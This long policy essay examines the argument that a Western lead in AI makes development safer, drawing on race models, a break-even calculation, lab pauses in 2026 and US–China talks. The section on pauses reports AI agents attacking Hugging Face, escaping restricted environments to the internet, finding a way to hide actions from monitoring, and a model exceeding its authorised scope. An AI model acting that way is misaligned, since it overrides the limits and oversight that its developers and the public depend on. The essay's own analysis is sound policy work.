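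The United States and China look like the dangerous case, since Chinese labs are capable and seem to be months rather than years behind. A lead of 12 to 24 months might leave China too weak to gamble, as Anthropic would hope, or just close enough to try. The model doesn't show which, because it uses three abstract levels of knowledge instead of months.

It also assumes that each state knows how advanced the other is, that both would rather lose than suffer the disaster, and that a state that has fully mastered the technology can no longer cause one. When several equilibria are possible, Stafford and colleagues study the least dangerous one, so their results describe rivals who coordinate fairly well.

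The same model casts doubt on the claim that time spent on safety research makes everyone safer. Suppose such research cuts the risk of the most powerful version of a technology from 20% to 15%. If this leads a state to deploy it instead of a weaker version with a 5% risk, the research has tripled the danger. These numbers are illustrative, and Stafford and colleagues find that further improvements do reduce the risk once a technology is safe enough. But a developer that uses its lead for safety research may offset some of the gain by deploying a more dangerous system.

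### Could the rivals agree to stop?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue against the race from its own premises, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally. A rival that believed this would have reason to attack or sabotage the leading project before it succeeded, and both sides would have reason to cut corners on safety. They conclude that each government should prefer to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. They see lack of trust as the main obstacle, which monitoring might reduce.

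The argument is strongest against people who think superintelligence would decide the whole contest. It applies less to Anthropic, which expects the contest to continue indefinitely, because China would have less reason to attack if coming second were bearable. The argument also depends on governments taking the danger of losing control seriously. If officials dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues think they may, they are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to stop building it.

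Other models differ on whether self-interest leads to restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner gains so much that players deploy early no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Making the danger clearer might therefore not be enough to stop them.

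A lead might not make an agreement easier to reach either. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is the right size. This gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that talks with China go best when the American lead is large.

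### A break-even example

In the models by Armstrong and Stafford, the competitors hold different positions but would behave identically if they swapped places. This leaves out the safety gap, on which the safer-hands argument depends. The simple calculation below includes it, using only illustrative numbers.

Suppose a Western developer would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it won, and its rival would have a 20% chance. Without racing, the Western developer wins 60% of the time, so the total risk is:

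0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%

Racing raises its chance of winning to 80%, but the haste adds 3 percentage points to both developers' risks:

0.8 × 13% + 0.2 × 23% = 15%

Racing loses by one point, even though the Western developer is twice as safe and becomes much more likely to win. The extra 20% chance of winning replaces a rival with a developer whose risk is 10 points lower, so it saves only 2 points, while the haste costs 3. In general, racing lowers the total risk only if:

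increase in the chance of winning × safety gap > risk added by haste

| Change to the example | Risk without racing | Risk with racing | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 14% | 15% | Not racing |
| Haste adds 1 point instead of 3 | 14% | 13% | Racing |
| The rival's original risk is 30% | 18% | 17% | Racing |
| Racing raises the chance of winning to 95% | 14% | 13.5% | Racing |
| The rival also speeds up, so the chance of winning stays at 60% | 14% | 17% | Not racing |

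If we change one number at a time, racing breaks even when haste adds 2 percentage points of risk, when the rival's original risk is 25%, or when racing raises the chance of winning to 90%. Nobody knows the real values well enough to say whether racing would help or hurt.

Aschenbrenner could make a strong case that the calculation stops too early, because the winner can use its lead to improve safety. In the original example, racing becomes the better choice if the Western developer uses its lead to cut its own risk by more than 1.25 percentage points. If it cut that risk by 5 points, the total would fall to 11%. The benefit then depends on whether developers slow down when they are ahead.

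The calculation also counts only catastrophes, but some people might think it bad for China to win even without one. In the example, racing lowers the chance of that outcome from 32% to about 15%. Anyone who considers it more than about 6% as bad as a catastrophe should prefer to race. Because this threshold is so low, people who agree on every probability can still disagree about racing. But the calculation would need a similar adjustment for any harm short of catastrophe that a Western winner might do.

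Two other policies do better than racing in this example. If chip controls raised the Western chance of winning to 80% without making anyone hurry, the total risk would be 12%. Sharing safety methods that cut the rival's risk from 20% to 15% would also bring the total to 12%, even if each side's chance of winning stayed the same. Rendall and colleagues favour such sharing because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. They note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe could offset part of this benefit too.

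The calculation also leaves out war. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind could lead a government to delegate nuclear decisions to AI or to attack before its rival gained a decisive advantage. They think Aschenbrenner assumes too readily that America could reach superintelligence without provoking such an attack. They doubt that either country would start a preventive war over data centres that look harmless, since both have nuclear weapons. But they think that might change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. In the table, racing comes out ahead by at most one point, so even a 1% risk of a catastrophic war would cancel its advantage.

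### Is China racing to the same goal?

A race for superintelligence needs at least two competitors who want it. Rendall and colleagues write that China's public statements and behavior don't obviously suggest it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy or the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also find U.S. policy inconsistent. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but the government has since allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

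In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander described China's plan in 2025 as "fast follow". He says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then it will accept models one to two years behind America's and try to win by using AI more widely in factories, robots and drones. Alexander thinks most Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence, or they would be far more worried about a gap of that size. He names DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as an exception.

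Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party is highly motivated to lead in AI, and cites the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and chips. This spending is good evidence that China wants to be a leading AI power, but a government could spend as much to modernise its industry and army without trying to build superintelligence.

The evidence that China isn't racing also has weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues rely largely on other analysts and on public behaviour, which wouldn't reveal a secret project. Alexander's account comes mostly from personal conversations and is now about a year old. Chinese models now trail by less than the one or two years he described, and TC260's 2026 framework says that AI already improves itself. Chinese officials may therefore be starting to take self-improvement seriously, and it could make a short lead decisive. Perry World House and RAND's *The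 Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race will intensify as AGI gets closer.

If China is mainly following, and depends on American chips and models, it speeds up when American labs do. The American lead might then hardly grow, so racing would raise the chance of winning by less than in the example, while the added risk from haste would be the same.

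China may also feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that America is racing, according to Rendall and colleagues. Both sides would then take more risk without improving their chances, as in the last row of the table. Supporters of racing can answer that China would eventually recognise the importance of superintelligence anyway, and that America should use the time before it does. That would be a reason to race early, but it wouldn't reduce the risks of haste.

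### Competition between American companies

A lead over China doesn't help much if another American company is close behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety depends on its distance from the nearest rival, wherever that rival is. An American lab that was a year ahead of every Chinese lab but only two months ahead of another American lab would have only those two months to use for safety work.

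In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner partly accepts this concern. He calls security a tragedy of the commons because a lab that slowed down to improve it might lose ground to other American labs. Astral Codex Ten compares Mark Zuckerberg's job offers of up to $1 billion to individual AI researchers with the budget of about $50 million a year that the US agency responsible for stopping chip smuggling had for that work. These figures suggest that competition between American companies attracts more money than the effort to keep chips from China, but they don't measure how much each rivalry affects safety.

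The heads of two leading labs have said they would accept a pause if everyone else did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support one if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer a coordinated pause, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and model the problem. In their model, two identical firms develop a technology that becomes riskier, or at least no safer, as it advances. Each firm can stop developing it for good and keep earning money from what it has already built. The danger comes only from further development and depends on how advanced the leading firm is.

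A firm keeps developing the technology as long as the extra profit from progress outweighs the added danger. As an illustration, if another month of work would raise a monopolist's future profits by 2%, it would accept up to about a 2% risk of disaster from that month. If it had a rival, the same month might raise its profits by 3%, so it would accept up to about a 3% risk. Competition therefore pushes the technology further than a monopolist would take it.

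But the firms do stop if each can immediately see when the other has stopped. Once the danger is high enough, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster. They always continue until disaster when each strongly suspects that the other would never stop. Faster detection can even make matters worse for a while, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

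This is consistent with the earlier finding that information is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues consider what teams know about one another's abilities, while Fudenberg and Koh consider whether a firm can see that its rival has stopped. A government could make it easier to verify that labs had stopped without publishing how capable their models were.

Fudenberg and Koh note that their model may also apply to countries. But companies within one country have an advantage over rival countries, because one government can impose the same rules on all of them. Rendall and colleagues say regulation can sometimes prevent a race to the bottom within a state but is much harder to impose between states. American executives may also fear a domestic competitor's success less than China's, which would mean lower enmity and more caution. Domestic rivals still create plenty of pressure, as Anthropic's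 reason for dropping its pledge to pause suggests.

### How much speed does safety cost?

A common objection to AI safety laws is that they would let China take the lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the laws under discussion in 2025 would add only 1–2% to the cost of training a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly required large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous capabilities, report serious problems and protect whistleblowers.

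Alexander started from the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, which he put at $5 million and $15 million. He guessed that a company might spend $25 million on similar tests, about a thousandth of the $25–75 billion he expected GPT-6 to cost. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delays would make the real figure about ten times higher, or 1% of the model's cost. He allowed another 1% for likely future demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

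Alexander believed that America had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. An extra cost of 2% would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time to the lead, the lead would shrink by only three to six days. Chip policy has a much larger effect. Alexander cites projections by IFP that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed broad chip sales.

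He argues that safety rules might even help America stay ahead. Rules on securing model weights also hinder Chinese spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. Modest rules might prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules.

Alexander bases his 1–2% estimate on informal conversations and concedes that it might be wrong by a factor of ten. An extra cost of 20% would mean a delay of about one to two months by the same calculation, which matters a good deal if the lead is only several months. A dollar estimate may also miss delays that money can't shorten, such as a lab's wait for an outside auditor before releasing a model.

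The estimate doesn't cover the most demanding precautions either. The six-month pause that Aschenbrenner imagined, for example, would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, and could use up all of the lead that Anthropic estimated in 2026. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for alignment research and to take people and money away from it. Rules that require disclosure and testing wouldn't replace that research, though America could adopt them without losing much ground to China.

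## Have Western labs used their lead to slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, but for weeks at most, and nearly always after something had gone wrong. The safer-hands argument depends on labs slowing down for longer, and before something goes wrong. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner claims that "every month of lead will matter for safety", which is true only if the leader uses some of those months to slow down. Amodei has since proposed a longer, coordinated slowdown, but he also wants to hold China back, which makes it harder to get China to join.

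### What the labs stopped

| What stopped | For how long | What it followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until August 28 | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Break-ins by Claude models |
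| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to October 1 | A research model reaching the internet |
| The public release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | Tests in which it exceeded its authority |
| Anthropic's first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, between November and January | No particular accident |

On August 18, OpenAI announced a pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for another ten days, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so the delay to its best model can't have been long.

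Anthropic described its own pause on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had also halted hacking tests run by outside companies. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says it covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models. Customers apparently kept their access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool built into popular web software, and could have let attackers run their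 own code on other people's systems.

This is the best evidence that even a short pause can make AI safer. But OpenAI gave its account on October 23, three weeks after it had restarted, so the public couldn't judge the repairs first. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

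OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The decision was probably expensive, since OpenAI had already paid to develop the model. But a lab can still use an unreleased model internally, and the Hugging Face attack came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

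Only Anthropic's last delay was clearly preventive. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company postponed the start of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei wrote that two developments had convinced him that labs must improve their models more slowly: AI had begun to speed up the work of building its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

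He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

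1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts, such as METR's, the access its own employees have. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
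3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and had begun working with evaluators by November. "Pacing" doesn't mean halting training, and Amodei expects progress to keep feeling fast.

He also accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. He therefore wants a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. To get it, he would refuse to sell China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and stop unauthorised distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists limits on chipmaking equipment and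 better protection against model theft among his proposals.

### How much slowing the lead allows

The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than the American lead on most estimates. If China continued at full speed, democracies that slowed down alone would fall behind before they had gained that much time. But Chinese labs might have to slow down too, because they learn so much from American ones.

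ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate how a US slowdown would affect the American lead. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trail by about seven months on average. IFP calculates that the top American labs' roughly 16-to-1 advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese labs recover about half of it through distillation. If American labs kept building but held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of fresh models to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American labs' computing power or on automated research would shrink the lead, but ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it.

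These figures are rough. IFP had little evidence on how much distillation helps, and relied partly on DeepSeek's own experiments. ChinaTalk thinks Epoch's seven-month estimate understates the lead, because American labs often keep their best models in-house for months before release.

Stopping distillation, as Amodei wants, might lengthen the lead towards 13 months. But Chinese labs would then depend less on American progress, so each month of American delay would shorten the lead by closer to a full month. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data distillers collect from its models by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them.

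### The answers

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let embedded evaluators into OpenAI. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

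Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. In a phone call to Jensen Huang, which Huang played to an industry conference, Trump said of AI taking over the world that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to an NBC News report cited by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (2026). He also said that "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would cost America its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. By November, Trump sounded slightly more cautious. He still opposed "globalist regulation" but said of superintelligence that "we have to watch it".

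Trump and Amodei both want to keep China behind, but Amodei wants to develop AI more slowly and with tighter controls than Trump does. Trump has been more willing to sell China chips, and NDTV says his administration has also held back from sanctioning Chinese companies over distillation.

In its official answer, Beijing accepted that AI might escape control but rejected "fearmongering". Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, was blunter. He told Global Times that front-runners want their rivals to slow down once staying in front becomes difficult, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". He was wrong if he meant that literally, because OpenAI began an 11-day pause within days and Anthropic later postponed its next training run. He could still argue that neither delay changed who was ahead.

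### Do the pauses support the argument?

The pauses do show that leading labs will give up some time for safety, even when it sets back their business. OpenAI lost a planned product. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Altman also said safety concerns would delay the company's sale of shares to the public.

The delays also took place with a much smaller lead than Aschenbrenner thought necessary. He imagined a developer two years ahead pausing for six months, a quarter of its lead. If the American lead is seven months, Anthropic's six-week delay is about a fifth of it, and OpenAI's 11 days are about 5%. But these fractions overstate how much of the American lead was used, because each delay stopped work at one company while other American companies continued. Anthropic lost time mainly to OpenAI and Google rather than to China.

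The labs may not have needed a lead to slow down. Meta delayed Muse when it was not ahead, and most of the other pauses began because a company had discovered that its systems were unsafe to run. A lab level with its rivals might have stopped for the same reason, since agents that attack other people's servers bring lawsuits and bad publicity. A better test is whether a lab slows down when nothing has gone wrong, and of these cases only Anthropic's delay in November clearly meets it.

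Even then, Anthropic did less than Amodei thinks the law should require. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, compared with Anthropic's own 14 days. He presents the company's measures as first steps, so the wait may grow. Still, the difference gives some idea of how much caution a company will forgo when its competitors don't have to match it.

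The companies and their defenders cite rivals as a reason not to slow down more. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes a prisoner's dilemma between the American companies, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. He adds that investors would probably punish a company that slowed down. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its delay, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

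The leader would lose less from an agreed slowdown than from a unilateral one, because every lab would keep its place. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for a slowdown. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and leads others to do the same. On that view, the company delayed by weeks, but its success may have sped up other labs by years.

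### Asking a rival to slow down while holding it back

China has an obvious reason to refuse Amodei's terms, because the chip controls are meant to keep it behind and an agreement to slow down would help keep it there. In the earlier model by Stafford and colleagues, a capable and hostile laggard in that position gambles on technology it doesn't understand. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

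The wording of the proposal may also do harm. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". He grants that the export controls may be sound, but would put more emphasis on what both countries stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in talks to limit nuclear weapons.

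China can also retaliate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington has to "tread carefully" because Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, which are needed to make high-tech weapons, and because American data centres use many Chinese parts.

Anthropic argues in its "2028" paper that China is most likely to cooperate on safety if America keeps its advantage in computing power. Beijing's agreement to talks in the autumn of 2026 gives this limited support. Most of the controls were in force at the time, so they don't rule out every kind of cooperation. But American models were then only months ahead, so talks didn't require the much larger lead that Anthropic wants.

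### What the US–China dialogue produced

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade negotiations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Beijing called dialogue with America an "important pathway" for AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

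Progress after that was slow. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun. About seven weeks after the two countries had agreed on the incident channel, he still described it as something they were establishing. He also expected the countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

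After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council welcomed the idea but warned that, unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

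By early December neither government appears to have announced a formal round of the dialogue, though they may have held one privately. None of the measures Bessent described would slow AI development in either country. Rivals can take these steps while still competing, since both gain from a warning about an escaped system, whoever is ahead.

A slowdown would require each side to check what the other's labs were doing. IFP recommends that the US government use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

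## Is the argument nationalism or commercial self-interest?

The companies that make the safer-hands argument stand to profit from it, and some versions of it judge China more harshly than America. Neither fact shows the argument is false, but a company's word that China is the greater danger should count for little without evidence that others can check. Critics also say that talk of a race helps to start one, and they could be right even if Western AI is safer.

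### What the companies gain

American AI companies present their success as a matter of national security. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, argues in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that this framing wins the AI companies government support, makes calls for regulation look like help for China, and encourages officials to treat the companies as too strategically important to fail. Heidy Khlaaf, the group's chief AI scientist, adds in its *The A.I. Cold War* that the framing helps companies avoid safety checks on military uses of AI.

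The tactic of citing competition with China to oppose antitrust action is older than ChatGPT. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photograph of his notes showed the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* recounts that in 2021, while Congress was considering antitrust bills, twelve former senior security officials warned that such bills could harm America's position. Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies.

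In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). It also argued that national security required a broader right to train models on copyrighted work. The same year, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the ban never took effect. Advertisements for the ban, quoted in Lawfare, said "we can't let China get the upper hand". In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the China specialist Samm Sacks calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

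These cases embarrass the companies but do little to weaken the safer-hands argument, because none of the requests depended on American AI being safer, and a ban on state AI laws would probably have made it less safe.

Anthropic's critics accuse it of using China to get more regulation. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, argues in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers* that Anthropic exploits real dangers to justify rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. According to Global Times, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan to slow AI development "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit. A large company can afford tests and audits that might ruin a smaller competitor.

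The charge of commercial self-interest is stronger against Anthropic's proposals on Chinese models, which compete with Claude on price, than against laws like California's and New York's, which apply mainly to large developers. Leamer thinks a model with 80% of the best model's ability at 20% of its cost would attract far more customers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies to protect Anthropic's advantage. Limits on chip sales and distillation would reduce competition from Chinese models whether or not they improved safety.

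The timing of Amodei's plan also looked suspicious. Global Times points out that he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the day after news broke that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion in a public share sale at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the leading AI companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason, according to the Los Angeles Times. But Amodei had been making his case about China since 2024, and Anthropic says it has called for regulation for several years, so the share sale might explain when he published the essay but not where he got his views.

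*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pitch in which Anthropic told investors that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The premise that an early leader gains lasting influence is therefore also a reason to invest in Anthropic. Chinese models were only months behind in 2026, so the pitch now looks overconfident.

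### Does it assume Western virtue?

Critics who call the argument chauvinist object that advocates start from how the Chinese government treats people at home and conclude that its AI would endanger everyone else. But a repressive government can be cautious abroad, and a democracy can start wars. Amodei himself concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their government. Deciding whose AI the rest of the world should fear also requires comparing how the two countries behave abroad.

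Some advocates use language that invites the charge of nationalism. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei hoped that democracies might turn their advantage in AI into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Alex Karp, the head of the military software company Palantir, told investors in 2025 that his company was dedicated to "the service of the West" and would occasionally help to kill its enemies. Such language may not reassure people outside the West, in Lagos or Jakarta for example.

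Critics also complain that advocates treat China as a single hostile actor. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, of the Asia Society, says the Chinese government hardly knew about DeepSeek until its models became famous, then rebuked the company's founder for releasing such a good model openly, but changed its mind when the rest of the world reacted well. He says it is "complete BS" that China won't slow down if America does. According to Graylin, China's internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before release, though these checks cover political messaging as well as safety.

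Both sides can cite DeepSeek. The company evidently wasn't following a state plan, but the government felt entitled to tell it what to publish. If a Chinese lab built something decisive, it might not stay independent for long.

Advocates can fairly reply that criticism of a government isn't contempt for its people, who are often its first victims. Aschenbrenner tries to avoid assuming Western virtue by basing his case on a society's ability to correct its mistakes. The charge of chauvinism is more convincing against people who infer from the Chinese government's conduct that Chinese engineers are careless, or who assume that any American lab is better than any Chinese one. In the Future of Life Institute's grades, xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. Someone who would still choose xAI is just taking their own country's side unless they have another reason, such as the courts and elections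 that constrain American companies.

### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. They warned that describing it this way might itself encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely.

If American officials believe that China is racing for a decisive advantage, they may restrict its access to chips. Chinese officials may see this as a rival trying to hold their country back, and spend more on AI and on making their own chips. The Americans could then point to this spending as proof that they were right. Each government may only want to protect itself, but neither can be sure of the other's intentions, so each prepares for the worst. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

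Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, returned to the subject in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). Amadori and colleagues quote him accepting that the leader in AI might one day be able to keep its advantage indefinitely. But in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* he argues that American companies are racing to AGI and China is not, so there is time to avoid the contest he fears.

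Some evidence suggests that China has reacted to American policy. Graylin says DeepSeek developed cheaper methods because it couldn't buy the best American chips, and that a Chinese food-delivery company has since trained a very large model on 50,000 Huawei chips. However, these companies were reacting to export controls rather than to essays about a race, and Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the controls began. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also acknowledged that race talk reflected real changes, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. Nobody can say how much of today's competition would exist without the race talk.

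Amodei gave a similar warning in 2017, when he said that an AI race between America and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He now wants America to have as large a lead as possible. The two positions are compatible if a large lead would remove the competitive pressure. But if America's pursuit of that lead convinces China to try harder, Amodei will have helped create the danger he warned about.

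Talk of an AI race can also narrow the safety gap by making American AI less safe. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that governments are giving up lasting safety rules for a lead that may disappear within months. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Blocking safety laws to keep supposedly safer American AI ahead removes part of what would make it safer. Supporters of the ban on state laws made this mistake, while Anthropic avoids it by calling for compulsory testing.

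If this criticism is right, and exaggerated talk of a race eventually created a real one, critics must also accept that a government deciding what to do in 2026 can't ignore the race just because people exaggerated it in 2018. The criticism is a reason for both countries to speak and act differently from now on, but it isn't evidence about which of them would handle AI more safely.

### Critics who disagree with one another

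People who distrust the companies' motives agree on little else. AI Now wants stronger regulation of American technology companies. Leamer wants fewer rules and American AI used worldwide, and he has no doubt that America should beat China. The environmental group Food & Water Watch, in *The Real "AI Race" Isn't With China*, calls the race story a "convenient lie" because the industry uses it to justify enormous data centres, which the group opposes.

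Critics concerned with AI safety don't agree either. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he feared that companies would lose control of AI, told the Associated Press that the companies' warnings weaken public pressure that could otherwise achieve something. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in the same report that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms, such as the military use of AI.

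Global Times, which the Chinese state runs, has as obvious an interest as Anthropic. Its articles on Amodei promote Chinese open-weight models, which it says account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, and quote experts who oppose American restrictions. It also borrows part of its case from Sacks and other Americans, so its agreement with them adds little. Agreement between AI Now and Leamer is more informative because they want opposite things. Both say companies use the fear of China for commercial gain, though they disagree about which companies do it and how.

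AI companies also have different interests. AI Now notes that export controls closed off a huge market for Nvidia and angered Nvidia and Oracle. Jensen Huang's claim that there has been too much alarm about AI deserves as much suspicion as Amodei's claims.

### From motive to falsehood

A locksmith who warns about burglars may be right, even though he sells locks. His financial interest affects only how strongly his warning counts as evidence, which depends on how likely he would be to give it if there were no burglars.

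The table applies this to the claim that frontier AI would be more dangerous under Chinese control. The listener starts at 50% confidence and then hears one of four speakers make the claim. All the numbers are invented.

| Speaker | Chance of saying it if it is true | Chance of saying it if it is false | Listener's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
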